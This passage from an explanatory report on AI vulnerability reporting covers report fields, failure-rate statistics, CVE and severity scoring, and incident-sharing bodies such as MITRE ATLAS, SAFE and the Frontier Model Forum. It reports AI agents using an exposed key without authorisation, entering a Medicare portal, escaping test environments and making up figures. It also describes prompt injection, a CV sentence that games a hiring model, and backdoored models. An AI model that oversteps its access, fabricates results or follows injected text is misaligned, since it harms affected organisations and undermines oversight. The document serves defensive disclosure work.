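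Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In the early tests, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found before, and described what got in their way. Their feedback improved the form, but it is little evidence of how the public will use it. The experts consulted came mostly from North America and Europe, and the list of them has no category for ordinary users or for firms that buy AI products. Longpre and colleagues also postpone work on supply-chain flaws, such as a fault the hiring assistant inherited from its downloaded model.

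### A complete report on the hiring assistant

Suppose an analyst at one of the 200 employers notices that a certain sentence can get a weak CV onto the shortlist. The table shows a full report, with FLARE-AI's six required fields first. The analyst describes the sentence only in general terms, because several people may read the report before there is a fix.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Analyst at an employer that uses the product, with a contact address |
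| System | Hiring assistant, release 4.2; underlying model unknown |
| Class | No known harm, but someone could misuse it: vulnerability |
| Description | Adding one sentence to a rejected CV sometimes puts the applicant on the shortlist. The sentence contains nothing about qualifications, so it should make no difference |
| Impact | Economic: better applicants lose their place, and employers interview unsuitable people |
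| Time | 2–3 November 2026 |
| Access route and place | Recruiters' web page, with CVs uploaded as PDF files, in the United Kingdom |
| Settings | Shortlist cut-off of 70 points out of 100; vendor's standard instructions; one advertisement for a warehouse manager |
| Failure rate | 12 of 200 rejected CVs reached the shortlist with the sentence added; 1 of the same 200 did so when resubmitted unchanged |
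| Steps to repeat | The sentence and the 200 invented CVs, in an encrypted file for the vendor only |
| Session numbers | All 400 runs, so that the vendor can find them in its logs |
| Policy | The vendor's product page promises scores based only on job-related qualifications |
| Who else is affected | Probably all 200 employers, and other products if the cause is in the downloaded model |
| Disclosure | Not public; the analyst has told nobody else and plans to publish after 90 days |

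Without the release number, the report would still look complete, but the vendor would probably test its current release. If the vendor had retrained the model since 3 November, the sentence might no longer work, and staff could close a valid report while employers using the older release remained exposed.

If a report leaves out the access route, the vendor could investigate the wrong component. Some employers might send CVs as plain text through a programming interface, which bypasses the library that converts PDF files. If the fault is in that library, an engineer who tests through the interface will never see it.

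The settings matter because the sentence may add only a few points. With a cut-off of 70, those points move some applicants onto the shortlist. If the vendor tested with a cut-off of 80, perhaps none of the 200 would make the shortlist, even though every score had gone up. FLARE-AI's published list of fields has no separate field for settings, so a reporter would have to include them in the steps for reproducing the problem.

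The analyst couldn't name the underlying model because the vendor doesn't tell its customers which one it uses. The vendor can still triage the report because it knows which model it downloaded. But if the report went only to a public registry, nobody there could connect it with a report about another product built on the same model.

### Failure rates as evidence

An AI hiring assistant may give the same CV two different scores, so one surprising result could be due to chance. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports about a system's outputs state how often relevant requests produce the bad result.

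The sentence worked in 12 of 200 trials, or 6%. Another 200 trials would probably give a slightly different number, so the analyst should add a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. A good method for small rates is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]

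With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the centre is 0.068 and the margin is 0.034. The result can therefore be reported as "12 failures in 200 trials, 6.0%, 95% confidence interval 3.5% to 10.2%." If many people repeated the test and calculated the interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

A simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n], gives 2.7% to 9.3% here, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures in 20 trials, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as though the fault were impossible, while the Wilson interval extends to about 16%.

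One of the 200 unchanged CVs used as a control reached the shortlist, which gives an interval of 0.1% to 2.8%. This is entirely below the interval for CVs with the sentence, so random variation in the scores is unlikely to explain the difference.

The vendor can also use the rate to work out how many tests it needs to reproduce the fault. If the true rate is 6%, an engineer who tries 20 CVs has a 29% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs to try 49 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A low rate per attempt can still be a serious problem, because an unsuitable applicant who uses the sentence in 20 independent applications has about a 71% chance that it will work at least once.

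After a repair, the vendor should run the test again. Suppose 4 of 200 CVs (2%) now get through. The interval is 0.8% to 5.0%, which overlaps with the earlier one. The sentence probably works less often than before, but the evidence is weak, so the vendor should run more trials before announcing a fix.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the analyst had used 20 CVs ten times each, the trials would not have been independent, and the interval would be too narrow. The analyst should also decide what counts as a failure before starting, and report every trial. Even then, the 6% applies only to similar CVs for this job at this cut-off, so it doesn't predict the rate for nurses or accountants.

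Outsiders can do this kind of work with enough help. Longpre and colleagues describe an event at DEF CON 32, a hacker convention, where participants submitted statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes. The organisers gave everyone a document describing what the model was meant to do. Most people who find a flaw in a commercial product don't have guidance that clear.

### Why AI flaws resist classification

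With most software vulnerabilities, a given version either contains the fault or does not, but AI models have no such clear division. The hiring assistant rejected a CV and later shortlisted it unchanged, and nobody would call that an attack. Ordinary inconsistency becomes a flaw at some rate between 1 in 200 and every time, and somebody has to choose that rate.

The choice depends on policy. The vendor promised scores based only on job-related qualifications, so a sentence unrelated to them should not affect the score. But if the sentence were "I learn quickly and enjoy working in a team", some employers might want it to count, so the same behaviour would be a flaw for one customer and a feature for another. A reporter can make the complaint much clearer by naming the promise or rule they think the system broke.

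It can also be hard to tell how many flaws there are. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, who advised the FLARE-AI team, points out that a person who spots a problem in one system is not checking whether other vendors' products share it. Suppose the sentence also works on a rival product built from the same downloaded model, and both companies have since trained their copies further. One report might be enough if the original model is at fault, but the copies now differ, so a repair to one may not work on the other.

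People who report AI faults rarely know the cause. FLARE-AI's form includes a question about the factors responsible, but academic researchers objected that an outsider often can't tell whether training data, user feedback or the developer's instructions caused a fault. The categories of harm can confuse even experts. Some of those consulted couldn't tell whether "autonomy" meant a system acting on its own or people losing control over their choices.

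For these reasons, it makes sense for a form to collect the facts first and leave the final category to whoever triages the report. But automatic forwarding limits how much classification can be postponed, because the first classification affects who receives the report.

### When an AI flaw can receive a CVE identifier

Some AI flaws qualify for a CVE identifier, but many do not. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisations that assign identifiers may not base a decision solely on the type of technology, so they have to apply the same tests to AI as to other software.

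The rules do not discuss each kind of AI flaw, so some entries below involve interpretation.

| Case | Can it get an identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A library runs harmful code hidden in a model file | Yes, for the library | Ordinary software vulnerability |
| Text from an outsider makes an AI product reveal private data | Yes, for the product | Loss of confidentiality |
| Someone tampers with a published model to add hidden behaviour | Possibly | The rules allow identifiers for products modified to become malicious |
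| A clever request gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules (a jailbreak) | Usually not | Often no security impact, and the rules generally exclude ways around inherently imperfect detection |
| A model invents facts or scores a group unfairly | No, unless it also affects security | No security impact |
| A fault exists only on the provider's own servers | Yes, with a special label | The rules cover hosted services |
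| A flaw affects an experimental model that was never released | Normally not | The product was never publicly available |

A flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and discuss code, meant that an attacker could obtain the contents of a private discussion by hiding instructions in text that GitLab's AI feature would read. This technique is called prompt injection. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, publicly lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303, along with the affected GitLab versions. Users could install a corrected version, as they would for any other vulnerability.

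Longpre and colleagues write that only two CVEs related to machine learning exist, from 2020 and 2023. The GitLab record, published in February 2025, shows that their count is too low. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain and those about attacks on AI itself.

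The main disagreement is over whether a model should have its own CVE. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that it almost never should. In NVIDIA's view, a model that leaks training data or is fooled by a misleading input is still turning inputs into outputs, as its developers intended, and the fault lies with the application that gave strangers unrestricted access or failed to check the results. NVIDIA compares this with a database that runs a harmful query because a website passed it on without checking. It also argues that an identifier is useless if it describes a weakness that every model has. It makes one exception, for models deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, because users can identify those files and avoid them.

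NVIDIA is right about weaknesses that all models share, since an identifier would not help anyone choose a safer version. Its argument is weaker when one model has a specific, repeatable fault that the next version lacks. Firms that downloaded the faulty version need a warning whether or not somebody planted the fault. Filters in each application might help, but every firm would then have to discover the problem and build its own defence.

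The CVE Program's own advisers mostly agree with NVIDIA. The program's AI working group, formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, drafted a guide to which flaws should get identifiers. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that the software built around a model is usually where the trouble lies, and only seldom the model. The draft covers prompt injection and faults in how software loads model files.

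Companies also set their own limits. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products, mainly for software it distributes to users. Its policy generally excludes faults on its servers, and does not cover jailbreaks or invented facts at all. Leaving out server faults is practical because the company can repair them without any action by users. But a customer may still need to know that a fault exposed its data for a month.

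The maker of a product has 72 hours to assign an identifier to a vulnerability that is already public. If it declines or doesn't reply, a supervising organisation within the CVE Program must judge the case and can direct someone else to assign one. In doubtful cases, the rules recommend assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the problem under a common name.

The hiring assistant is one of the doubtful cases. Its vendor might find that the model treats the sentence as an instruction, which would mean that an outsider has altered a result they should not control. That would resemble the GitLab flaw, although it damages integrity instead of confidentiality. Or the model may have learned from past hiring records that people who write such sentences tend to get the job. NVIDIA would call that a statistical property of the model and refuse an identifier. The analyst sees the same behaviour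 in both cases, so they can't know in advance whether the flaw qualifies for an identifier.

### Severity scores for AI

CVSS, the standard severity score, fits AI flaws poorly. Assuming the hiring assistant receives CVs over the internet, the attack needs no account or further action, and the only damage is a slight loss of integrity, the flaw scores 5.3 (medium) under version 3.1 if the assessor considers the attack simple. If the assessor considers it complex because it works in only 6% of attempts, the score is 3.7 (low). The formula doesn't include how often an attack works, so the score depends on how each assessor interprets "complex". A flaw that affects none of the three security properties scores zero, however unfair or dangerous the output is.

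*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) finds that CVSS 3.1 also has no direct way to represent an attack that runs up the operator's bill with a flood of requests, or one that traps an agent in an endless loop of tool calls. The paper considers version 4.0 better suited to AI services because it describes an attack's requirements and surroundings in more detail. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a different risk score, argues that CVSS also does not account for how an AI system changes over its life.

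Other general scoring methods can give different ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scored attacks on language-model systems with both CVSS 3.1 and an older method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. One attack was rated medium under CVSS but low under OWASP's method, which also considers the attackers' skill. OWASP's labels don't always follow its point totals either, as one attack scored 33.1 points and was labelled "medium", while another scored 32.1 and was labelled "high". This can happen because the method sorts likelihood and impact into broad bands before combining them, so an attack whose impact is just above a boundary can get a higher label despite a lower total.

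OWASP has since developed AIVSS, a score specifically for AI agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026). The central idea of AIVSS is that an agent's abilities amplify an ordinary weakness. If the hiring assistant only proposes a shortlist, a recruiter may notice an unsuitable applicant. If it also rejects people and books interviews by itself, the same sentence does more damage before anyone notices.

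An AIVSS score starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score. The assessor then rates ten factors that could make the agent more dangerous, and adjusts the result for the level of threat and any safeguards in place. Spektion, a security company, notes that each organisation does the AI part of the calculation itself, so the score can reflect how that organisation uses the agent. The drawback is that two organisations may score the same flaw differently.

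Spektion also describes AIVSS as depending on a published CVE, which would rule out most of the flaws in the table above. That reading seems too strict, because an assessor can work out a CVSS score without a CVE. OWASP itself also scores ten general categories of risk, such as misuse of an agent's tools, that are not individual vulnerabilities. In the same document, OWASP cautions against treating ratings as measurements. A factor rated 1 is worse than one rated 0.5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a total with a decimal point can look more exact than the judgements behind it.

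AIVSS addresses agents that can do more harm than ordinary software. It is less suited to problems such as unfair scoring or false medical advice, which may have no security component for its factors to amplify. FLARE-AI's separate ratings for individual and social harm fit those cases better, although they rely on the reporter's opinion.

None of these scores could replace the details in the analyst's report. To decide how quickly to act, the vendor needs to know that the sentence worked in 12 of 200 trials, that 200 employers use the product and that the sentence is not yet public, none of which a score of 5.3 or 3.7 would show.

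## How today's AI sharing communities work

A research non-profit, a club of leading developers, an alliance of technology companies and several public databases each collect some AI incident reports, but no central body receives them on everyone's behalf. These organizations and databases differ in who may send a report, who may read it and what readers can do with it.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

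MITRE, the non-profit that runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. MITRE and Microsoft launched it in 2020 with other contributors and modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions.

ATLAS sorts its information into tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as acquiring resources or doing damage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation is a measure that stops a technique from working. A case study describes one real attack, or one realistic exercise by professional testers, as a series of techniques.

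One technique MITRE added in 2024 is called "Publish Hallucinated Entities". Language models sometimes recommend a software library that doesn't exist. An attacker can publish a harmful library under the invented name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. A programmer who knows about this can check where a recommended library comes from before installing it.

In November 2023, MITRE announced that the ATLAS community would focus on sharing incidents and vulnerabilities, to build an anonymised collection of real attacks. MITRE also widened the community's scope beyond security to include incidents involving equitability (whether a system treats groups of people fairly), interpretability, reliability, robustness, safety or privacy.

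The channels for sharing supply-chain practices were more open: a GitHub page and a group on the messaging service Slack that anyone could join. Organisations were to use them to compare what worked for them with AI bills of materials (machine-readable lists of a system's components), model signing (which shows who published a model file and that nobody has changed it), and records of where models and data came from.

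The exchange accepts reports of incidents that the ATLAS catalogue isn't designed to describe. ATLAS lists the techniques adversaries use, but a hiring assistant can mark down older applicants without an adversary being involved. The exchange can accept a report of that incident, but the report would not add a technique to ATLAS. The new techniques MITRE has since announced all concern attacks.

### Reporting as a way in

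On 2 October 2024, MITRE (2024) launched AI Incident Sharing, a confidential exchange it had developed with more than 15 companies. Anyone can use a public website to report an attack on an AI system or an accident involving one. A group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised reports. MITRE considers organisations that submit incidents for membership of this group, so reporting can lead to access to others' reports, though MITRE does not guarantee it.

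The arrangement discourages companies from hiding their own failures while reading about other people's. It also gives members a reason to be discreet, since each has a report in the collection that it would not want made public. But an organisation that has had no incident, or has not noticed one, has nothing to contribute, and it may need the warnings most. The vendor of the hiring assistant would be in that position until it received the analyst's report.

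According to *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the website records incidents in a format based on STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), which security teams already use to exchange information about attacks. A STIX file is a bundle of linked objects. One might describe the affected software, another the attacker's method and another the victim.

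For the hiring assistant, one object would describe release 4.2, another would describe the trick with the added sentence, and a link would record that the trick works on that release. If a second report described the same trick in a rival product, a program could connect the two reports. MITRE could also delete the object that names the employer and leave the rest intact. The format can carry Traffic Light Protocol labels too. MITRE's version adds details about the AI components, the users affected and how the incident was detected. Because MITRE publishes ATLAS in the same format, a report can link directly to the technique it describes.

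Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, promised faster incident sharing and reproducible vulnerability reports for the following year. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, reported in May 2026 that ATLAS had gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It had also moved to monthly releases and produced its first Rapid Response Report, a quick analysis of a new incident with advice for defenders. The team had written scripts that let an organisation safely stage certain attacks on its own chatbot.

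MITRE's announcements do not include the number of incidents people have submitted. The number of case studies doesn't reveal it either, because MITRE also writes them from published research and test exercises. Twenty case studies could come from 200 confidential reports or from none, so outsiders can't tell whether offering access persuades companies to report.

The 16 organisations behind the latest work include Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the security firm CrowdStrike. Most of them buy and defend AI systems. They know what an attack looks like to the organisation being attacked, but they usually can't retrain the model that failed.

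### SAFE's draft rules for agents

The Open Secure AI Alliance produced the draft rules that followed the Hugging Face breach. NVIDIA announced the alliance in July 2026, days after the breach became public, and it soon had more than 120 members. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, opened the alliance's draft for comment. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange, and it is modelled on the United States' confidential aviation reporting system.

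Most of the draft concerns AI agents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the events that a member would have to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and believing an environment was simulated does not remove the duty to report. Without that rule, a company could leave a break-in unreported because its model mistook a real system for part of a test.

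Members would have to preserve the agent's instructions, the record of its steps, the tools it called, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. An agent may take different steps each time, so the original record could be the only evidence of how it got in.

The deadlines come in stages. All are from Axios except the 72-hour limit for customers, which is from Cybersecurity Dive. The last column shows the deadlines for the Medicare breach, assuming they run from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had a written record of the breach.

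| Duty | Deadline | Date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | From 12 August |
| Tell customers about a credible exposure of data | 72 hours | 15 August, if any customer's data was exposed |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 18 August |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 11 September |
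| Report on repairs | 90 days | 10 November |

Services Australia heard from OpenAI on 10 September, and the public heard on 24 September. SAFE's rules could have removed most of the 29 days between the written record and the e-mail. They would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when nobody at the company had recorded the breach, because a reporting deadline only helps once somebody has noticed it.

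The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' club described below, objects in general to fast deadlines. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that a timetable can rest on the implicit assumption that the company has already found the cause, which leads to premature and unreliable reports. The Medicare e-mail supports this point, because it left Services Australia with a wrong impression about credentials. SAFE's stages are a fair answer to the objection, because the first report goes to a confidential group and later reports can correct it.

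Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs on why threat intelligence about agents needs its own sharing channel. When a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, there is often no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent's failed attempt to get past a barrier never makes the news.

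The draft leaves out many problems. Its listed events don't cover the sentence that gets a weak CV onto the hiring assistant's shortlist, because that sentence doesn't make the assistant enter anyone else's system or reveal a secret. Unfair scores and false medical advice are left out for the same reason.

SAFE also still appears to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments in early September, and the alliance has not announced a final version since. On 1 December, NVIDIA released the alliance's most recent project, a set of tools for measuring the risks of AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance when the draft came out. In October, they had still not joined, and neither had Google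 or Meta, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

### The developers' private channel

Those four companies already have an arrangement for sharing with competitors. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose other members are Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

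- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, hacking, or a model's ability to act on its own

The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, all of which must serve safety or security. If one company reports that its model has become good at finding software vulnerabilities, another may use that information to prepare its defences but not to build a better product.

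Before the agreement, the Forum had practised sharing material that was already public or about to be. For example, it made sure that researchers at other companies heard about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. The Forum had also used the channel to develop test data on biology and computer security requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

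The Forum credits this exchange with concrete safety improvements at its member companies, but it gives no examples or numbers, so the only evidence is the members' own word. The exchange does show that some developers share reports with competitors, within limits, though Longpre and colleagues found that developers seldom do. A member of the public who finds a flaw in many models still can't rely on this channel, because only member companies take part.

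The Forum chose this narrow scope because it believes a broad exchange buries members in reports without context, whereas a narrow one brings together the teams already working on a problem. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, made a related argument to a committee of the US Congress in June. He said that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions, because the people in those channels already trust each other (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

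That is probably true for the six members. But Hugging Face and Mistral, a European developer that releases models for anyone to download, are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but that would still leave out organisations such as Services Australia, whose systems an agent might enter.

The agreement covers models that act on their own, so the June and July breaches fell within its scope. The Forum's published updates on the agreement predate both breaches, so they can't show whether OpenAI used it to warn the others.

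OpenAI has since begun to publish such cases itself. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports on six incidents that the company released in September, when it also committed to publishing future ones promptly, even before it has fully dealt with the behaviour. In one, a model trying to answer a routine question about earnings in a Californian county found an exposed key to an online service and used it without authorisation. It still failed to get the figures and made some up.

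OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, 25 days before another of its models went into the Medicare portal looking for a different statistic. The company already had the kind of warning Krell describes, but it was not enough. Somebody has to turn a finding into a barrier or a test, and sharing reports doesn't do that by itself.

### Public registries

Anyone can read the public registries, which collect their material in very different ways.

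The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in the real world. Anyone may submit a report, and editors at the Responsible AI Collaborative, an independent non-profit, decide what to log. Reports about the same event, often news articles, share an incident number. According to Trustible (2026), a software company that sponsors the Collaborative, the database had gathered more than 5,000 reports over eight years. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, the last of which was 1618. These figures suggest an average of more than three reports per incident.

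Trustible has no say in what the editors log. Its product lists the AI systems a customer uses and alerts the customer when a new incident involves the same vendor, model or kind of use. An employer with the hiring assistant on its list would hear about a related published incident without searching for it. This gives a public registry some of the usefulness of a closed exchange, at least for Trustible's customers.

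The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by another non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, focuses on weaknesses rather than incidents. It covers security, ethics and performance faults in models and datasets, so it can include biased or unreliable output, which CVE does not cover. Each AVID report records one piece of evidence about a fault, and a vulnerability entry can draw on several reports.

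The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor needs no submissions. It detects incidents in reports from reputable international news outlets, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its data comes from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. In mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database had numbered by the end of July.

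The monitor counts crimes that people committed with the help of AI, so its larger figure doesn't mean that it has found ten times as many faults. Two of its November entries, for example, concern fake influencers in shopping scams in Serbia and a hacker in Spain who used AI tools for extortion. Neither headline points to a component that a developer could repair.

News coverage is also an unreliable measure of how often AI goes wrong. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if AI became safer, but also if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reported incidents and hazards into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This can show policymakers which kinds of harm are getting relatively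 more coverage. But a monitor based on news reports can't warn anyone about an event that a company has kept secret, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared there for the first 97 days.

The table compares all six. The row for SAFE describes the draft.

| Community | Who reports | Who reads | What is verified | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Trusted contributors, who may qualify by reporting | MITRE publishes no standard of proof for submissions | Anonymised incident data; ATLAS itself adds public techniques, mitigations and case studies |
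| SAFE | Member organisations | SAFE and the affected parties first, the public later where appropriate | Reviewers would examine the whole system and could draw on preserved records | Tests, detection rules, recommended settings and guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | The same six | The Forum describes no outside check | Private warnings, test data and some published guidance |
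| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Everyone | Editors apply a published method | Numbered incidents with their sources |
| AVID | Anyone | Everyone | Editors review the evidence | Public entries on weaknesses in models and datasets |
| OECD monitor | Nobody directly; software collects news | Everyone | The news outlets do their own checking | Counts, trends and links to articles |

### From an incident to a shared defence

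ATLAS documents the ShadowRay case in enough detail to follow it from the incident to a defence that other organisations can use. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across many computers. Users send it work through an interface called the Jobs API, which did not check whether the sender had permission. In late 2023, the Ray team dealt with several newly found vulnerabilities, but people disagreed about whether the missing check was a vulnerability or a feature. Security scans therefore did not warn companies about it.

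Over seven months, unknown attackers ran their own jobs on other people's machines, stealing sensitive information and using the computing power to mine cryptocurrency. According to slides by MITRE, the data at risk included passwords, private keys and access tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the hijacked machines and computing time, while the slides give a total impact of over $1 billion.

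The security company Oligo published an account of the attacks. The ATLAS team then wrote a case study, which breaks an attack down into steps and matches them with techniques in the catalogue. A defender can look up each technique to find mitigations. The same release of ATLAS added two mitigations that would help here. A company can use the first, an AI bill of materials, to check whether any of its systems contain Ray. The second is logging access to AI models and components, so that the company can search the logs for signs of an intruder.

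The last step, writing detection rules, is up to each organisation. A bank that runs Ray could write one rule that raises an alarm whenever a job arrives from outside its network, and another for machines under heavy load when no training is scheduled. Neither rule depends on whether the missing check counts as a vulnerability, so defenders don't have to wait for that dispute to end. Other banks can copy the rules and change only the network addresses.

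The ShadowRay case study came out at the end of September 2024, six months after the date of the damage estimate on MITRE's slides, so it could help later targets but not the first ones. The monthly releases and Rapid Response Reports should shorten that delay. Nothing indicates that ShadowRay reached MITRE through the confidential website, which had only just opened. The case study shows that ATLAS can make a published incident reusable, but without figures it is harder to judge whether the private reports lead to defences in the same way.

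Defending against an agent's behaviour requires a different approach, because there may be no faulty interface to watch. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* mentions RAMPART, an open-source tool from Microsoft that turns incidents into tests that run again whenever the software changes. The Californian case would work well as such a test. Testers could put a statistic behind an access control in a closed environment, leave a key where the agent will find it, and count how often the agent uses the key.

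Such a test has to run many times. Even if the agent leaves the key alone in all 100 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its violation rate extends to 3.7%, or up to 37 violations per thousand such requests. A published test can also lose its value if a developer trains a model to pass it, because the model may learn to ignore that particular key and still use others. An exchange could reduce this problem by publishing some versions of a test and withholding others.

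### Who should be able to read the reports

The argument for closed exchanges is that companies will say more in private. A report on a break-in by an agent may describe an unfixed weakness, a customer's network or a safeguard that failed, any of which an attacker could use. The developers in the Forum also exchange collections of working jailbreaks, which would be reckless to post publicly.

The case for open access is that nobody can predict who will need a warning. The vendor of the hiring assistant doesn't belong to any of these groups, and neither do most firms that build products on downloaded models. Outsiders also can't check what a closed group does. The published evidence doesn't show whether the Forum has prevented serious harm or whether its members exchange very little.

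Most of the conflict disappears if an exchange separates the details of an incident from its lesson. If an agent used an exposed key, for example, the vendor needs to know that agents do this and how to test for it, but not which company's agent it was. MITRE and the SAFE drafters have both chosen this arrangement, in which reports are confidential and the guidance drawn from them is public.

SAFE's weak point is that a member would publish its preliminary report only when appropriate and subject to security, legal and investigative constraints. A company that wants to stay silent can nearly always cite one of these. An exchange could limit this by publishing how many reports it holds, how many are past the 30-day mark and the general reason for each delay. This would reveal no secrets and would provide figures that MITRE and the Forum have so far not given.

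### Who should run the exchange

NVIDIA, which started the Open Secure AI Alliance, has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to AI developers and releases its own open models. According to Tech.eu, Mark Weatherford, who heads NVIDIA's cybersecurity policy, said at a conference in Prague that the company wanted to get ahead of discussions in the White House and Congress about new AI laws. A sceptic could conclude that the alliance exists partly to head off regulation.

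The alliance responds that NVIDIA doesn't control it. The Linux Foundation took it over in September, and the SAFE draft recommends independent governance in which no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend only as observers, and the rules would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. These protections are sensible on paper, but SAFE isn't operating yet, so they are untested. They will matter most when a finding embarrasses a large member. Infosecurity Magazine reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If that happens, two of SAFE's five named drafters would belong to the same corporate group.

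In Prague, someone also suggested to Weatherford that competitors would not really share. Weatherford conceded that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, but pointed to the number that had joined and the hundreds waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, had told Axios in August that there had been very little pushback. The membership figures show interest in the alliance, but they are weak evidence of how candid members will be, because a company can join without ever sending a report and SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that send one.

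The missing members are a bigger problem. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, as Cybersecurity Dive noted, so an exchange for such incidents needs reports from those two developers more than from anyone else. When asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said only that several big companies had not signed. OpenAI and Google did sign the open letter supporting open-source AI that led to the alliance, so they do not oppose all of its aims.

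Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the alliance and the Forum, but they can't freely pass warnings from the Forum to the alliance, because the Forum's agreement restricts its information to member companies. The gap between the two groups may widen. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

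There is a good argument for letting vendors lead at the start, because they have the logs, engineers and money. The Forum also had a working agreement more than a year before SAFE's first draft. Once an exchange starts judging whose safeguards failed, it needs a host with no product to protect. MITRE comes closest because it doesn't sell AI models, but only one of the Forum's six members, Microsoft, is among the organisations that supported MITRE's latest work on ATLAS.

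## Coordinating a fix across many developers

AI researchers who had found a flaw in several companies' products repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report it. A coordinator can spare researchers from telling each company separately. This neutral body passes a report to every affected party and helps them agree on when to publish. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), founded after the Morris worm, does this for ordinary software and has begun to handle AI cases too.

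### A weakness in several makers' chips

Many AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs). Tyler Sorensen, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, found that some GPUs let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory. On a shared machine, one user could use this data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) includes a timeline of the disclosure.

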